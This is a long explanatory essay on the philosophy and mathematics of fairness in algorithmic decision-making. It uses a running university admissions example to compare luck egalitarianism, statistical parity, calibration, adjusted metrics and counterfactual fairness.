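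G. A. Cohen and Richard Arneson published their own versions of luck egalitarianism in 1989. Cohen credited Dworkin with adopting the idea of choice and responsibility, which he called "the most powerful idea in the arsenal of the anti-egalitarian right". Dworkin later rejected the label "luck egalitarian", which a critic had coined in 1999.

Luck egalitarians disagree about what luck should not affect. According to Tan (2008), in *A Defense of Luck Egalitarianism*, Arneson and (with qualifications) Cohen care about people's opportunity for well-being, while others care about how society distributes goods. Fairness measures count places, loans and prison sentences, so they fit the second view better.

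Natural talent is a harder problem. Rawls described everyone's starting point as the result of two lotteries, a social one that assigns family and class and a natural one that assigns biological potential. Nobody deserves the result of either. He still let talented people earn more, provided that the arrangement also does the most for those at the bottom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* quotes Dworkin, who called differences in wealth unfair when they are "traceable to genetic luck". Dworkin proposed to offset them by working out what insurance people would have bought against a lack of talent. On his view, a test that perfectly measured a gift for mathematics would therefore still reward luck. He wouldn't have to support assigning university places by lot, since the compensation could come through taxes.

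It may not be possible to separate talent from effort. A child who finds mathematics easy will probably enjoy it more and practise more, and nobody can say how much of the resulting score comes from talent and how much from effort.

Luck egalitarians also have trouble with admirable choices that leave the chooser worse off. Brouwer and Kloeg discuss Agnes, who rescues a neighbour from a burning house and gets hurt. She chose to take the risk, so many versions of the theory count her injury as option luck and leave her with the medical bill. Binns mentions people who give up a lucrative career to help others. An admissions office has the same problem with an applicant who studied less because she was nursing her father.

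The usual response is to add a "principle of stakes", which specifies how far people must bear the consequences of their choices. Under one such principle, they bear whatever happens. Under others, they bear only what they deserve, or only what it is best for society that they bear, and under either of these Agnes would probably have her bill paid. But the reason would be desert or the good of society, not the difference between choice and luck. A fairness measure based on luck egalitarianism therefore has to do more than sort an applicant's features into chosen and unchosen.

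### Roemer's comparison of effort

The economist John Roemer worked out how to compare people's efforts when their circumstances influence how hard they try. A pupil whose classmates never study, for example, will probably study less too. Roemer sorts people into types, each made up of people with the same circumstances. He regards the spread of effort within a type as a characteristic of the type, for which no member is to blame. So he measures people's effort by their rank within their own type. Two people with the same rank count as having tried equally hard, even if one did far more in absolute terms. He leaves each society to decide democratically what counts as a circumstance.

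*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with four job applicants, treating gender as the circumstance and years of education as the effort. Alice has five years of education, Anna three, Ben seven and Bob five. Alice's equal is Bob on an absolute comparison but Ben on Roemer's, because Alice and Ben each rank first for their gender. On Roemer's comparison, an employer may therefore offer Bob a worse job than Alice, although they have the same education.

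In the admissions example, let the two groups be the types and let the test score stand for effort. The ten applicants from A with 1500 then match the ten from B with 1600, and the next twenty from A, with 1450, match the twenty from B with 1550. A university that admits the highest ranks takes the top 30 from each group, which is exactly the split that statistical parity requires. This will happen whenever people of the same rank have the same chance of a place, because a group's selection rate is the average of those chances over all ranks:

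P(admitted | group) = ∫₀¹ P(admitted | group, rank π) dπ.

If the chances at each rank π are equal across groups, the average chances are equal too. But the averages can also be equal when the chances at each rank differ. For example, filling group A's 30 places at random would satisfy statistical parity but not Roemer's condition.

### Four premises for statistical parity

Using Roemer's ranks in this way attributes the entire gap between groups to circumstance. Someone who argues for statistical parity without them needs four premises:

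1. It is unjust for people to be worse off through circumstances they did not choose.
2. People do not choose which group they belong to.
3. The whole measured gap between the groups comes from circumstances that their members did not choose.
4. The decision in question is the right place to correct the gap.

If all four are true, the university should admit equal shares of A and B.

Even some people who care about equality reject the principle that unchosen disadvantage is unjust. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, discuss the view that parents never cause an injustice by reading bedtime stories to their children, even though this raises the children's measured intelligence. On this view, a gap between two groups could exist without being unjust if one group had a stronger tradition of bedtime stories, even though children don't choose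 their parents.

It is close to plain fact that people do not choose their race or sex, but less clear that they do not choose their religion. The encyclopedia's entry points out that most believers neither chose their faith nor control it, yet it would be odd for them to ask for compensation for the guilt it causes them. Cohen answered that this guilt isn't bad luck, because the believers would not get rid of it if they could. Under his test, discrimination by employers is still bad luck, because believers would gladly get rid of it.

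The bigger danger is assuming that because people did not choose their group, they did not choose anything in which the groups differ. Nobody in group A chose to be in it, but some of its members may have chosen to spend the summer on something other than the test. Binns's *Fairness in machine learning* (2018) gives an example from criminal justice. If women reoffend less often than men, equal release rates could keep women in prison longer despite their lower risk.

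Hertweck and colleagues say that luck egalitarians need not require statistical parity if the measurements are accurate and the groups differ only through choices for which their members are fully responsible. But they question whether this could happen. If two groups start with the same potential and one makes different choices on average, something must have caused the difference, and the members can hardly be responsible for that cause. Roemer gives much the same reason for using ranks. The argument is a good one for groups that people are born into, as long as the groups really do have equal potential.

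Without that argument, the conclusion depends heavily on the word "whole" in the premise. Suppose that 50 of the 100 points between A and B come from worse schools and the other 50 from choices for which applicants are responsible. The university could add 50 points to every score in A and admit the best 60, using a lottery to break ties for the last places. On average, B would then get 40 places and A 20. The 30–30 split would correct for too much and the 1500 cutoff for too little. Binns defends the stronger assumption on practical grounds, arguing that treating a group's disadvantage as the full explanation is sometimes the simplest workable approach.

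Even if the entire gap is unjust, the admissions office may be the wrong place to correct it. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) cite simulations of bank lending in which equal approval rates gave the disadvantaged group many loans that its members could not repay. Defaulting left them much worse off than a refusal would have, and in many of the simulations this harm exceeded the benefit of wider access to credit. They add that equal opportunity in Rawls's sense also requires support and suitable education, which no statistic about the bank's decisions can measure.

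In the admissions example the result is more favourable. The 30–30 split raises group A's graduates from 7 to 19 and its dropouts from 3 to 11. Whether that is good for group A depends on how bad it is to drop out. Total graduates fall only from 46 to 44. Better schools might be the ideal remedy, but they would come too late for anyone applying this year.

### A therapy and a flood

Hertweck and colleagues tested a rule much like the four-premise argument by looking for counterexamples. They distinguish between a person's innate potential, the abilities the person has developed, and the measurements of those abilities that a decision-maker sees. Measurement bias occurs when a test or a CV understates the abilities of one group. "Life's bias", their term, occurs earlier, when people with the same potential develop different abilities, for example because some can afford unpaid internships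 while others have to take odd jobs. The rule requires statistical parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and there is either measurement bias or an unjust life's bias.

The first case is a painful congenital disorder that shortens life. Pollution during pregnancy raises the risk, which is otherwise the same for everyone. Because of discrimination, mothers from the green group are poorer than mothers from the orange group and more often live near chemical factories. A therapy during pregnancy prevents the disorder but leaves the child with regular migraines, and a perfectly accurate test shows which children need it. The rule requires equal treatment rates for green and orange, since the groups have equal potential and injustice caused the difference. But doctors could equalise the rates only by treating a child who would have been healthy or by leaving a sick one untreated.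 Following the test gives every child what is best for that child, so nobody has a reason to complain about it.

The disadvantage is unjust, nobody chose it and it accounts for the entire gap, so the only one of the four premises that fails is the one about where to correct it. Equal rates of therapy would not compensate the green group for anything, whereas cleaning up the factories would. One could object that the case is unusual because the therapy benefits only some people. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many decisions are like this, since a place at a university that is too demanding can harm a student, and release on parole can harm a prisoner who then reoffends.

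In the second, contrasting case, a model decides where to send rescue drones after a flood. Most orange people live in the dense city and most green people in the suburbs, because both groups have a slight innate preference for living among their own. A drone saves more lives in the city, so a model that maximises rescues leaves an orange person ten times as likely to survive as a green person. Hertweck and colleagues think that fairness calls for statistical parity here, balanced against the number of lives saved, even though no injustice determined where people live. They admit that this example is less robust than the first.

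The rescue example may not support a group measure at all. The reason given is that everyone has an equal claim to rescue wherever they live, which is a claim about individuals. The rescue service could equalise the rates for green and orange people by flying to the green people who live in the city, but this would leave everyone in the suburbs no better off.

### A wealthy applicant from A and a poor applicant from B

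The argument for parity in admissions has the same difficulty, because luck egalitarianism is also about individuals. Suppose an applicant from A with 1450 grew up in a wealthy family, with private tutors and an expensive school, while an applicant from B with 1500 grew up poor and had neither. The 1500 cutoff admits the poor applicant and rejects the wealthy one, while the 30–30 split does the opposite. The split is meant to serve luck egalitarianism, but here it gives a place to the applicant with better luck at the expense of the one with worse luck, which is unjust by that same principle.

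A defender of parity can reply that belonging to group A may be bad luck in itself. If teachers expect less of everyone in A, wealth only partly protects a child from the effects. This gives the wealthy applicant from A some claim. But luck egalitarians compare people's circumstances as a whole, and low expectations would have to be very damaging to outweigh growing up poor.

The argument for parity must therefore also assume that group membership tracks luck well enough to stand in for it, which is an empirical question. If 80 of the 100 applicants from A grew up poor and 20 of the 100 from B did, treating everyone in A as poor and everyone in B as not poor would be wrong about 40 of the 200. A university that knows its applicants' family income can do better by using it directly.

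It could also define finer types in Roemer's sense, such as wealthy A, poor A, wealthy B and poor B, and admit the same share of each. This would still be a group measure, but closer to the principle. Roemer's method cannot be extended to individuals, however, because it treats every difference within a type as a difference in effort. Ranks are less informative when a type contains fewer people, and if each person had their own type, everyone would rank first.

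### Equality of opportunity as a formula

Heidari and colleagues derive group measures from equality of opportunity. They divide a person's features into those for which it is acceptable to hold the person accountable, such as job-relevant education and experience, and those for which it is not, such as race, gender and perhaps postcode. Economists call these "effort" and "circumstance", though "effort" here can include talent and ambition. Heidari and colleagues leave it to others to decide which features belong in each category.

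They then compare the benefit d that a person ought to get on the basis of effort with the benefit a that the person actually gets. The difference, u = a − d, is the person's advantage, which is positive for people who get more than they are due. A perfect model would give everyone their due, so everyone's advantage would be zero. Since real models make mistakes, equality of opportunity becomes a condition on who gains and who loses from those mistakes.

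Under the Rawlsian version, people who are due the same benefit must have the same prospects of advantage whatever their circumstances. Write z for a person's circumstances and F for the distribution of advantage. Then

F(u | z, d) = F(u | z′, d) for all circumstances z and z′ and every level d.

The luck-egalitarian version replaces d with Roemer's rank π, the person's position among people in the same circumstances:

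F(u | z, π) = F(u | z′, π) for all z and z′ and every rank π.

Different assumptions about a and d then produce different fairness measures.

| Measure | What a person is due (d) | What a person gets (a) | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The same for everyone | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equalised odds | The true outcome | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | The squared error | Rawlsian |
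| Predictive parity, above and below the cutoff | The prediction | The true outcome | Luck-egalitarian |

If everyone is due the same, conditioning on d has no effect, so the two groups must have equal selection rates. If d is the true outcome, the decision must have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same true outcome, which is equalised odds.

The Rawlsian label for statistical parity may seem surprising, but it matters less than the assumption behind it, that everyone is due the same benefit. This assumption is stronger than anything in the four-premise argument. It implies that an applicant scoring 1300 has as good a claim to a place as one scoring 1600, even within the same group. The four premises require only that the groups be equally deserving overall, and Roemer's ranks lead to parity while still favouring the best applicants in each group. The labels also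 don't match the philosophers' dispute about talent. The two formulas differ in whether they count effort in absolute terms or relative to people in the same circumstances.

Heidari and colleagues' example of a case where everyone is due the same is an invasive examination that helps patients who have a disease and harms those who don't. They conclude that ill patients should have the same chance of the examination whatever their race, and healthy patients the same chance of avoiding it. This requirement is equalised odds rather than statistical parity. Statistical parity would require equal examination rates even if the disease were more common in one group, which would be a mistake here, as it was with the congenital disorder.

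To justify predictive parity, they have to assume that a person's prediction reflects what that person is accountable for. They find this plausible for drunk drivers, whom the law punishes for the risk they took whether or not they hit anyone. In another example, an online course uses students' study habits to predict who is ready for the oral exam. Students who fail must wait a year to try again, so a prediction of "pass" should be equally reliable for students of every race.

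The derivation is weaker than the examples because it treats the two possible predictions as the only two ranks, which works only if both groups have the same share of positive predictions. At the 1500 cutoff, the twentieth-best applicant in B has 1550 and gets in, while the twentieth-best in A has 1450 and does not. Roemer would compare these two applicants with each other, but predictive parity does not, because it compares only the people admitted from each group.

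The framework gives the impossibility results a moral interpretation. Equalised odds implies that people are accountable for their outcomes, and predictive parity implies that they are accountable for the predictions made about them. In most settings at most one of these assumptions is defensible, so Heidari and colleagues conclude that there is usually no moral reason to want both measures.

They also propose a measure that maximises the average benefit of the worst-off group while limiting the model's total error. They tested it on data from 1,994 American communities, using a model that predicts violent crime. A rival method, which controls errors, quickly closed the gaps in error between mostly white and mostly non-white neighbourhoods but left the disadvantaged group much worse off on average. Because they invented the formulas for how much each neighbourhood benefits, the experiment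 shows only that this can happen.

### Approximate justice

In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), Hertweck, Heitz and Loi explain differently how a principle about individuals could justify a measure about groups. They argue that theories of justice describe the ideal distribution between individuals, while group measures test how departures from that ideal fall on different groups, not whether a decision achieves it. Decision systems always make mistakes, so they can only approximate justice, and a system that comes close to the ideal overall may still make most of its mistakes at one group's expense.

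In one of their examples, a teacher's students all deserve a B, but the teacher gives a B to everyone in a large group and a C to everyone in a small one. Because the second group is small, the grades vary little and the distribution looks nearly equal. Only a comparison of the two groups' averages exposes the bias. In another, a bank clerk decides on loans by tossing a coin. Group membership has no influence, so the averages match, but equally deserving people get very different results. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp make a similar point about a job lottery, which satisfies statistical parity but still seems unfair because it ignores merit. Someone who cares about both kinds of failure needs one test for individuals and another for groups.

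The wealthy applicant from A is a weaker objection to group comparisons if they are used to detect biased mistakes. Using them this way doesn't imply that every member of A had bad luck or that every member of B had good luck. It also doesn't imply that the university should correct the difference by moving places from one group to the other, since a difference in averages is only a sign that something may be wrong. A preprint of the paper adds that individual measures could be used to look for the same bias, though patterns are easier to see in groups.

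But the group test that Hertweck, Heitz and Loi propose for egalitarians compares average benefits, and a gap in benefits is the same as a gap in mistakes only under a further condition. If u is what a person gets and u* is what the person would get under the ideal, then

E(u − u* | A) = E(u | A) − E(u* | A),

and likewise for B. Equal average benefits mean equal average departures from the ideal only if the two groups would do equally well under the ideal. The students in the grading example meet this condition because all of them deserve a B. Whether groups A and B meet it depends on why A's scores are lower, which brings back the premise that the whole gap comes from unchosen circumstances.

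Someone who rejects that premise can still use the approach with a different ideal, such as that every future graduate should get a place. Under that ideal, the 1500 cutoff's wrongful rejections fall mainly on group A, as the group's low true positive rate shows, and equalised odds detects them.

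## Writing the same assumption into either family of measure

The case for statistical parity between groups A and B depends on how much of the 100-point gap comes from circumstances the applicants did not choose. Binns's central claim is that a university can build its answer into a measure from either family, group or individual. If he is right, the university should first decide how much of the gap it attributes to such circumstances, and its choice of family matters much less.

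### Traits, records and decisions

Binns takes some of his vocabulary from Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, who separate three things that people often run together. The "construct space" contains the traits a decision-maker would like to judge, such as intelligence or perseverance. The "observed space" contains the records that stand in for those traits, such as an IQ score or the answers to a questionnaire. The "decision space" contains the outcomes, such as a place or no place. Nobody can observe the traits directly, so an algorithm can only get from records to decisions, and whether it treats people fairly depends on how well the records reflect the traits. (Poe and El Mestari count four spaces, because they also separate what a college hopes to predict, such as success, from its recorded proxy, such as college grades.)

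People fill this gap in knowledge with assumptions, and Friedler and colleagues describe two common ones. "What you see is what you get" means that any two people are about as far apart in their records as they are in their traits:

|d_traits(x, y) − d_records(x, y)| ≤ ε for every pair x and y, with ε small.

"We're all equal" is an assumption about the traits alone. It means that every group has nearly the same distribution of them, so that

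W(A, B) < ε,

where W is the earthmover distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the members of one group to make it look like the other. In the admissions example, every applicant from A would have to move up by 100 points. On the raw metric, which divides score gaps by 300, that is a distance of 1/3. The two assumptions therefore cannot both hold here. If the scores are accurate, the groups' traits differ, and if the groups' traits are the same, the scores are distorted. Both assumptions can be false, however.

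"We're all equal" also has two readings. On the literal one, the groups have the same abilities and the records misrepresent them. Friedler and colleagues cite research relevant to this reading, which found that verbal SAT questions work differently for African American test-takers. On the other reading, the groups may well differ by the time they apply, but the difference comes from things like the local school, and the university should treat them as if they were equal. The mathematics is the same for both, but no study of the test could refute the second reading, because that reading is a moral claim about who should bear the consequences of a bad school.

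The right assumption also depends on which trait the university wants to judge. In the admissions example, students with the same score have the same chance of graduating whichever group they belong to, so a university that only wants to judge readiness to graduate can accept the scores as accurate. If it wants to judge innate potential, the same scores may be badly distorted. Friedler and colleagues allow for both policies, and for a third that uses admissions to even out differences in social class. A person can therefore consistently accept the scores for one purpose and reject them for another.

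### Two assumptions and four measures

Binns pairs each assumption about the gap with one measure from each family.

| Assumption about the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| It is due to personal choices | Raw metric | Equal calibration |
| It is due to unjust structures | Group-adjusted metric | Statistical parity |

If the admissions panel concludes that adversity lowers the scores of applicants from A by an average of 100 points, it can use a group-adjusted metric, which corrects recorded features for disadvantage attached to group membership. Binns uses the same figure, treating someone from A with 1500 as similar to someone from B with 1600. Adding 100 points to every score in A makes the two groups' scores identical. The cutoff for filling 60 places then moves to 1550, which admits 30 people from each group, the same split as under statistical parity.

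A rejected applicant from B with a score of 1500 has a complaint under the raw metric, because ten people from A with the same score and twenty with a lower one got in. Under the adjusted metric, those thirty people have 1600 or 1550, so they all rank above him and he has no complaint. He can still object that 100 points is too much, but then he is disputing the panel's assumption about the gap. The original 1500 cutoff produces the opposite complaint, because twenty applicants from A with adjusted scores of 1550 lose their places to twenty from B with 1500.

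(The 1550 cutoff is still too sharp for the Lipschitz condition. A lottery that respects the adjusted metric could let the chance of a place fall in equal steps from 70% at an adjusted 1600 to about 3% at 1400. It too would admit 30 people from each group on average.)

If the panel instead attributes the gap to choice, it can leave the scores unadjusted and use the raw metric, or it can require equal calibration, which accepts that graduation rates differ. Adding the points conflicts with both approaches. Among applicants with an adjusted score of 1600, 90% of those from B would graduate but only 70% of those from A, so the adjusted scores are no longer calibrated.

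Equal calibration is much looser than the raw metric, however, because it restricts what a score means but not how the university uses it. The university could keep the calibrated test scores, set a cutoff of 1550 for B and 1450 for A, and still arrive at the 30–30 split. It could also replace each person's score with their group's graduation rate, 66% for B or 46% for A. Those scores are calibrated too, but ranking people by them would give all 60 places to applicants picked at random from B, and some applicants from A with 1500 would lose out to applicants from B with 1400. Binns says only that equal calibration would probably protect the better-scoring applicant from B, other things being equal. Guaranteeing that protection requires a single cutoff and a score that uses all the available information. The measures in each row therefore suit the same assumption but need not lead to the same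 decisions.

Binns also suggests that equal error rates could express the assumption of unjust structures, and he interprets the COMPAS dispute that way. This is less convincing, because equalised odds compares people who had the same actual outcome and so leaves the gap in graduation rates uncorrected. A panel that thinks racism on campus keeps some students from graduating would want to correct that gap too. Equalised odds better suits a panel that distrusts the admissions test but trusts the graduation records.

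### Does each assumption need its own family?

Friedler and colleagues call a decision process fair if people with similar traits get similar decisions. They call it non-discriminatory if the step from traits to decisions does not distort the distances between groups much more than the distances within them. They prove that an individual mechanism guarantees fairness under the assumption "what you see is what you get", and that a group mechanism guarantees non-discrimination under the assumption "we're all equal". They infer that each assumption requires its own family of measures and that using the wrong one does harm. This seems to contradict Binns's table.

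They devote a section to how the assumptions relate to the two families, though Binns writes that they do not address this. The section pairs each assumption with one family, which is the view Binns argues against.

The disagreement mostly disappears given how they define the mechanisms. Their individual mechanism takes the distances between people straight from the records, as the raw metric does. Their group mechanism makes the groups' decisions match, as statistical parity does. Their proofs therefore cover only two of the four measures in Binns's table. An adjusted metric is meant to estimate how far apart people are in their traits. If the adjustment is right, "what you see is what you get" holds for the adjusted records, and their first result applies to an individual mechanism that uses those records. They come close to saying this when they describe methods that edit the data before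 training as attempts to reconstruct the traits.

### When only half of the gap is unjust

Binns calls his two assumptions the ends of a spectrum. Most real gaps presumably lie in between, and Friedler and colleagues describe such a case, in which two groups differ in their traits and bias in the records exaggerates the difference. Both kinds of mechanism then discriminate. A group mechanism treats the abler group as no better than the other, while an individual mechanism based on the records gives the abler group more than its lead deserves.

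In the admissions example, correcting for only 50 unjust points gave B 40 places and A 20 on average. Forty applicants, 30 from B and 10 from A, have an adjusted score of 1550 or more, and a lottery among the 40 with exactly 1500 fills the remaining places. The table shows the results of other adjustments.

| Points added in A | Lowest adjusted score admitted | Places for B | Places for A | Expected graduates |
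|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1500 | 50 | 10 | 46 |
| 50 | 1500, by lottery | 40 | 20 | 45 |
| 100 | 1550 | 30 | 30 | 44 |
| 150 | 1550, by lottery | 20 | 40 | 41 |

The last row is less far-fetched than it may look. Binns mentions the possibility that members of an under-represented group are better qualified than everyone else once we allow for bias. Equal selection rates would then still select too few of them.

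Neither group measure in Binns's table leads to the 40–20 split. Statistical parity requires 30–30, and a single cutoff on the calibrated scores gives 50–10. Requiring equal true positive rates would not lead to it either, because the split admits about 48% of the future graduates in B and 28% of those in A.

Relaxing statistical parity doesn't solve the problem. Dwork and colleagues define a version that tolerates a difference in selection rates of up to some ε. With ε at 20 percentage points, the 40–20 split passes, but so does 30–30, and so does giving 40 places to A and 20 to B. A group measure that does work requires equal selection rates at matching scores:

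P(admitted | A, score s − 50) = P(admitted | B, score s) for every s.

This measure compares statistics between groups, so it belongs to the group family. But it uses the same 50-point estimate as the half-adjusted metric, so anyone who can supply the estimate for one can supply it for the other. Binns's general claim therefore holds in the mixed case, though the two group measures he lists cover only the extremes.

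### A bank's repayment records

In Binns's second example, a bank finds in its records that men repaid their loans more often than women. (He based the case on a German credit dataset with a gap of 11 percentage points.) After consulting experts, the bank identifies several likely reasons. For instance, its clerks were more lenient with men who missed deadlines, and women were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. If the bank considers these reasons unjust, it can reweight the historical data to bring the groups closer together, or it can adjust women's late payments and expenses in a similarity metric. In both cases some man may lose a loan to a woman whose file looks worse than his, so he could still complain if the bank chose an individual measure.

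The two reasons may lead to identical formulas but have different consequences for borrowers, which Binns's table does not show. Lenient clerks make the record inaccurate, because a man and a woman who both paid ten days late have different entries. Correcting this makes the predictions more accurate, so even a bank that cared only about profit should want to do it. Unpredictable expenses, however, do make it harder to repay, so ignoring them may cost the bank money and leave some women with debts they cannot manage. The first correction relies on the literal reading of "we're all equal" and the second on the moral reading.

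The clerks also create a problem for equal calibration, because an auditor can test calibration only against recorded outcomes. If clerks marked a ten-day delay as a failure for women but overlooked it for men, a score could match the records perfectly in both groups and still understate how reliable women are. An auditor who relies on equal calibration therefore assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate, as well as the features.

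In the other version of the case, research finds no evidence of unjust structures, and the bank concludes that the borrowers are responsible for the differences. This conclusion is too hasty, because the research may have missed such structures, and some differences come from bad luck, which luck egalitarians would want to correct even if nobody had acted unjustly. Binns partly allows for this later, when he widens the assumption of choice to include other morally harmless causes.

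### Counterfactual fairness

Some researchers have tried to work out the right comparison between people from a theory of what causes their scores. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) describes this as the most popular interpretation of individual fairness.

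Write G for a person's group, X for their other recorded features and U for background causes that the group does not influence. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{G←g}(U) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ_{G←g′}(U) = y | X = x, G = g)

for every outcome y and every other group g′. The left side uses the person's actual group and the right side imagines a different one. Everything known about the actual person stays behind the bar on both sides.

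To calculate this, the university needs a causal model. Suppose it assumes that being in group A lowers everyone's score by exactly 100 points. An applicant from A scored 1450, so the university infers that her background value is 1550. It then changes her group to B in the model and recalculates her score, which is also 1550. The 1500 cutoff is unfair to her because it rejects her but would have admitted her as a member of B. A rule that uses only the background value passes the test, and here that means adding 100 points to every score in A.

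Leaving group membership out of the model would not achieve the same thing. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone will therefore overcharge members of that race. If it also knew each driver's race, it could tell how strongly a red car indicates aggressive driving.

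"Counterfactual Fairness" tests its method on a survey of 21,790 American law students by predicting their first-year grades. One version predicts each student's entrance-test score and earlier grades from race and sex, then bases the first-year prediction only on the part that race and sex do not explain. The typical prediction error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 when all the information was used. This procedure is close to adjusting scores by group. In the admissions example, the average is 1480 for group B and 1380 for group A, so an applicant from B with 1550 and one from A with 1450 are both 70 points above their group's average.

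Counterfactual fairness is assessed one person at a time, but the motive for it is egalitarian. *Egalitarian Machine Learning* (Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, 2023) connects it with substantive equality of opportunity, the principle that the most qualified applicant should get the position and that everyone should have had enough opportunity to become qualified. Counterfactual fairness often serves this principle because it discourages decisions based on skills that one group had less chance to develop.

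The two can differ, however. Castro and colleagues imagine an internship that requires fluent English and Spanish, so the employer sets a Spanish exam. Every student had to take a language class and could have chosen Spanish, but many Hispanic students speak Spanish at home and are fluent without the class. A Hispanic student who passes without having taken it might have failed if she had not been Hispanic, so the exam violates counterfactual fairness. Yet the exam seems fair, because everyone had the opportunity to learn Spanish and the job requires it.

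Castro and colleagues think the example also separates counterfactual fairness from luck egalitarianism, but that claim is harder to accept. The Hispanic student was lucky to become fluent at home, while her classmates had to give up another language to become fluent. A luck egalitarian could therefore agree with counterfactual fairness here and find the exam a little unfair, though few employers would do without it.

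In a second example, applicants to a law school come from two colleges with the same ethnic mix, and only one college offered a pre-law course in time. If the law school requires the course, it satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race, but it penalises students from the other college for missing a course they had no opportunity to take. Treating college as a protected characteristic would fix this case, but this approach would require listing every circumstance that might matter.

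The basic version of counterfactual fairness treats every effect of group membership as unfair, including effects on people's choices. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity in a model of Berkeley graduate admissions where no third factor influences both sex and admission. Women had a lower overall admission rate largely because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. The basic version counts that choice of department as an effect of sex and would require the university to cancel it out. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that correct only some causal paths. With these, a university could remove the 50 points that came from worse schools and leave the 50 that came from choices, if it could tell them apart.

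### A group measure in disguise?

A supporter of individual fairness may ask whether an adjusted metric is just statistical parity under another name. Individual measures were attractive because they compared people rather than groups, but an adjusted metric takes group membership as an input, and its 100 points come from a difference between group averages.

A proof by Dwork and colleagues partly supports the objection. They show that when no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest difference in selection rates that the Lipschitz condition permits between two groups equals the earthmover distance between them. On the raw metric that distance is 1/3, so the selection rates may differ by up to 33 percentage points. The 1500 cutoff produces a difference of 40 percentage points, so it violates the condition. After the full adjustment the distance is zero, so every rule that satisfies the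 condition also satisfies statistical parity.

Dwork and colleagues even suggest choosing parity first and deriving the metric from it. One starts with a metric under which the groups are far apart, then looks for the closest metric under which they are not. A university that did this would arrive at its 100 points without anyone having asked what caused the gap. Dwork and colleagues justify the new metric on the grounds that the original may miss potential that people could not develop because they lacked resources. But that is a factual claim about the applicants, and the calculation provides no evidence for it.

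The equivalence works in only one direction, though, because the adjusted metric protects individuals in a way that statistical parity does not. Filling group A's 30 places at random satisfies parity but violates the adjusted metric, because someone from A with an adjusted score of 1600 would have a 30% chance of a place, while someone from B with 1600 would be certain to get one.

Researchers have had much the same argument about counterfactual fairness. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that it is basically equivalent to statistical parity, which is also called demographic parity. They prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies parity. Conversely, they take any predictor that satisfies parity and declare its output to be the background cause U, so the predictor depends only on U and is counterfactually fair. They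 also found that two simple methods did better than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on several datasets. One of these methods rescales the predictions in each group to a common average and spread, which in the admissions example ranks people exactly as the 100-point adjustment does.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, accepts that the basic form of counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, but not the reverse. Silva objects that labelling a number a cause does not make it one. Parity leads to counterfactual fairness only under strong assumptions, such as that belonging to a group shifts everybody's score by the same amount.

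The admissions example makes that assumption. Suppose instead that the twenty applicants from A with 1450 would have scored 1500 as members of B, a gain of 50, the twenty with 1400 would have scored 1550, a gain of 150, and everyone else would have gained 100. The scores that A's members would have had still match B's actual scores, and the 30–30 split still satisfies parity. But the split is now counterfactually unfair to 40 of the 100 people in group A, because it admits the twenty with 1450, who would have missed B's cutoff of 1550, and rejects the twenty with 1400, who would have reached it. The university's records would be the same as before, because nobody takes the test both as a member of A and as a member of B.

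Silva is right that the two measures mean different things, but a university that has only group averages can calculate only a group adjustment. Its claim to have treated each person fairly then rests on an assumption it cannot test. Kusner and colleagues concede that such assumptions are generally impossible to refute, even with experiments, and should be treated as provisional.

Researchers also dispute whether the question makes sense. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* objects that the measure assumes one can change a person's race in a model and leave everything else about them the same. Anyone who thinks race consists partly of social circumstances such as income will doubt that this is possible. Kusner and colleagues think it is counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause, and cite experiments that randomly assign names to job applications. But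 those experiments vary how an employer perceives an applicant's race, which is much easier to imagine changing than the applicant's childhood.

### People who are not average

A group adjustment gives the same correction to people with very different lives. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, note that group statistics give meaningful guarantees only to the "average" member of a disadvantaged group. The same is true of a metric built from a group average. If adversity lowered the scores of half the applicants from A by 200 points each and did not affect the other half, the average loss would be 100 points, and adding 100 points to every A applicant's score would be the wrong correction for all of them.

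The bank has the same problem if it adjusts the figures of all women because many of them are single parents. It could instead adjust for single parenthood itself, just as a university could use family income, and here an individual measure has an advantage. Binns gives the example of two people with the same exam score, one of whom took the exam in a second language. A metric can rank that person higher without using any protected characteristic. If the metric corrects for the obstacles each applicant actually faced, it is no longer in effect a group measure, and it may not produce equal selection rates.

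This requires far more information than a group average does. The university would need to know how many points each obstacle takes off an applicant's score and which applicants faced it, and applicants would have a reason to exaggerate. These difficulties are the practical argument for a cruder correction by group.

### Who decides how many points to add

In the admissions example, each additional 50 points moves ten places from B to A, so whoever sets the number largely decides who gets in. Binns worries about leaving that decision to the organisation that runs the model, even if it is honest and competent. People can reasonably ask why a bank or a college should get to decide what counts as an injustice.

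Dwork and colleagues wanted an outside body to propose the metric. They also wanted organisations to publish the metrics they use, because colleges, lenders and advertisers already rely on them without saying so. Publication would at least let the rejected applicant from B see the 100 points he is supposed to dispute, though it would not show whether 100 is the right number. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) asks how far apart an employer should place two applicants with a year's experience each, one with a bachelor's degree and one with a master's, and concludes that the measure is unsuitable where no trustworthy metric exists.

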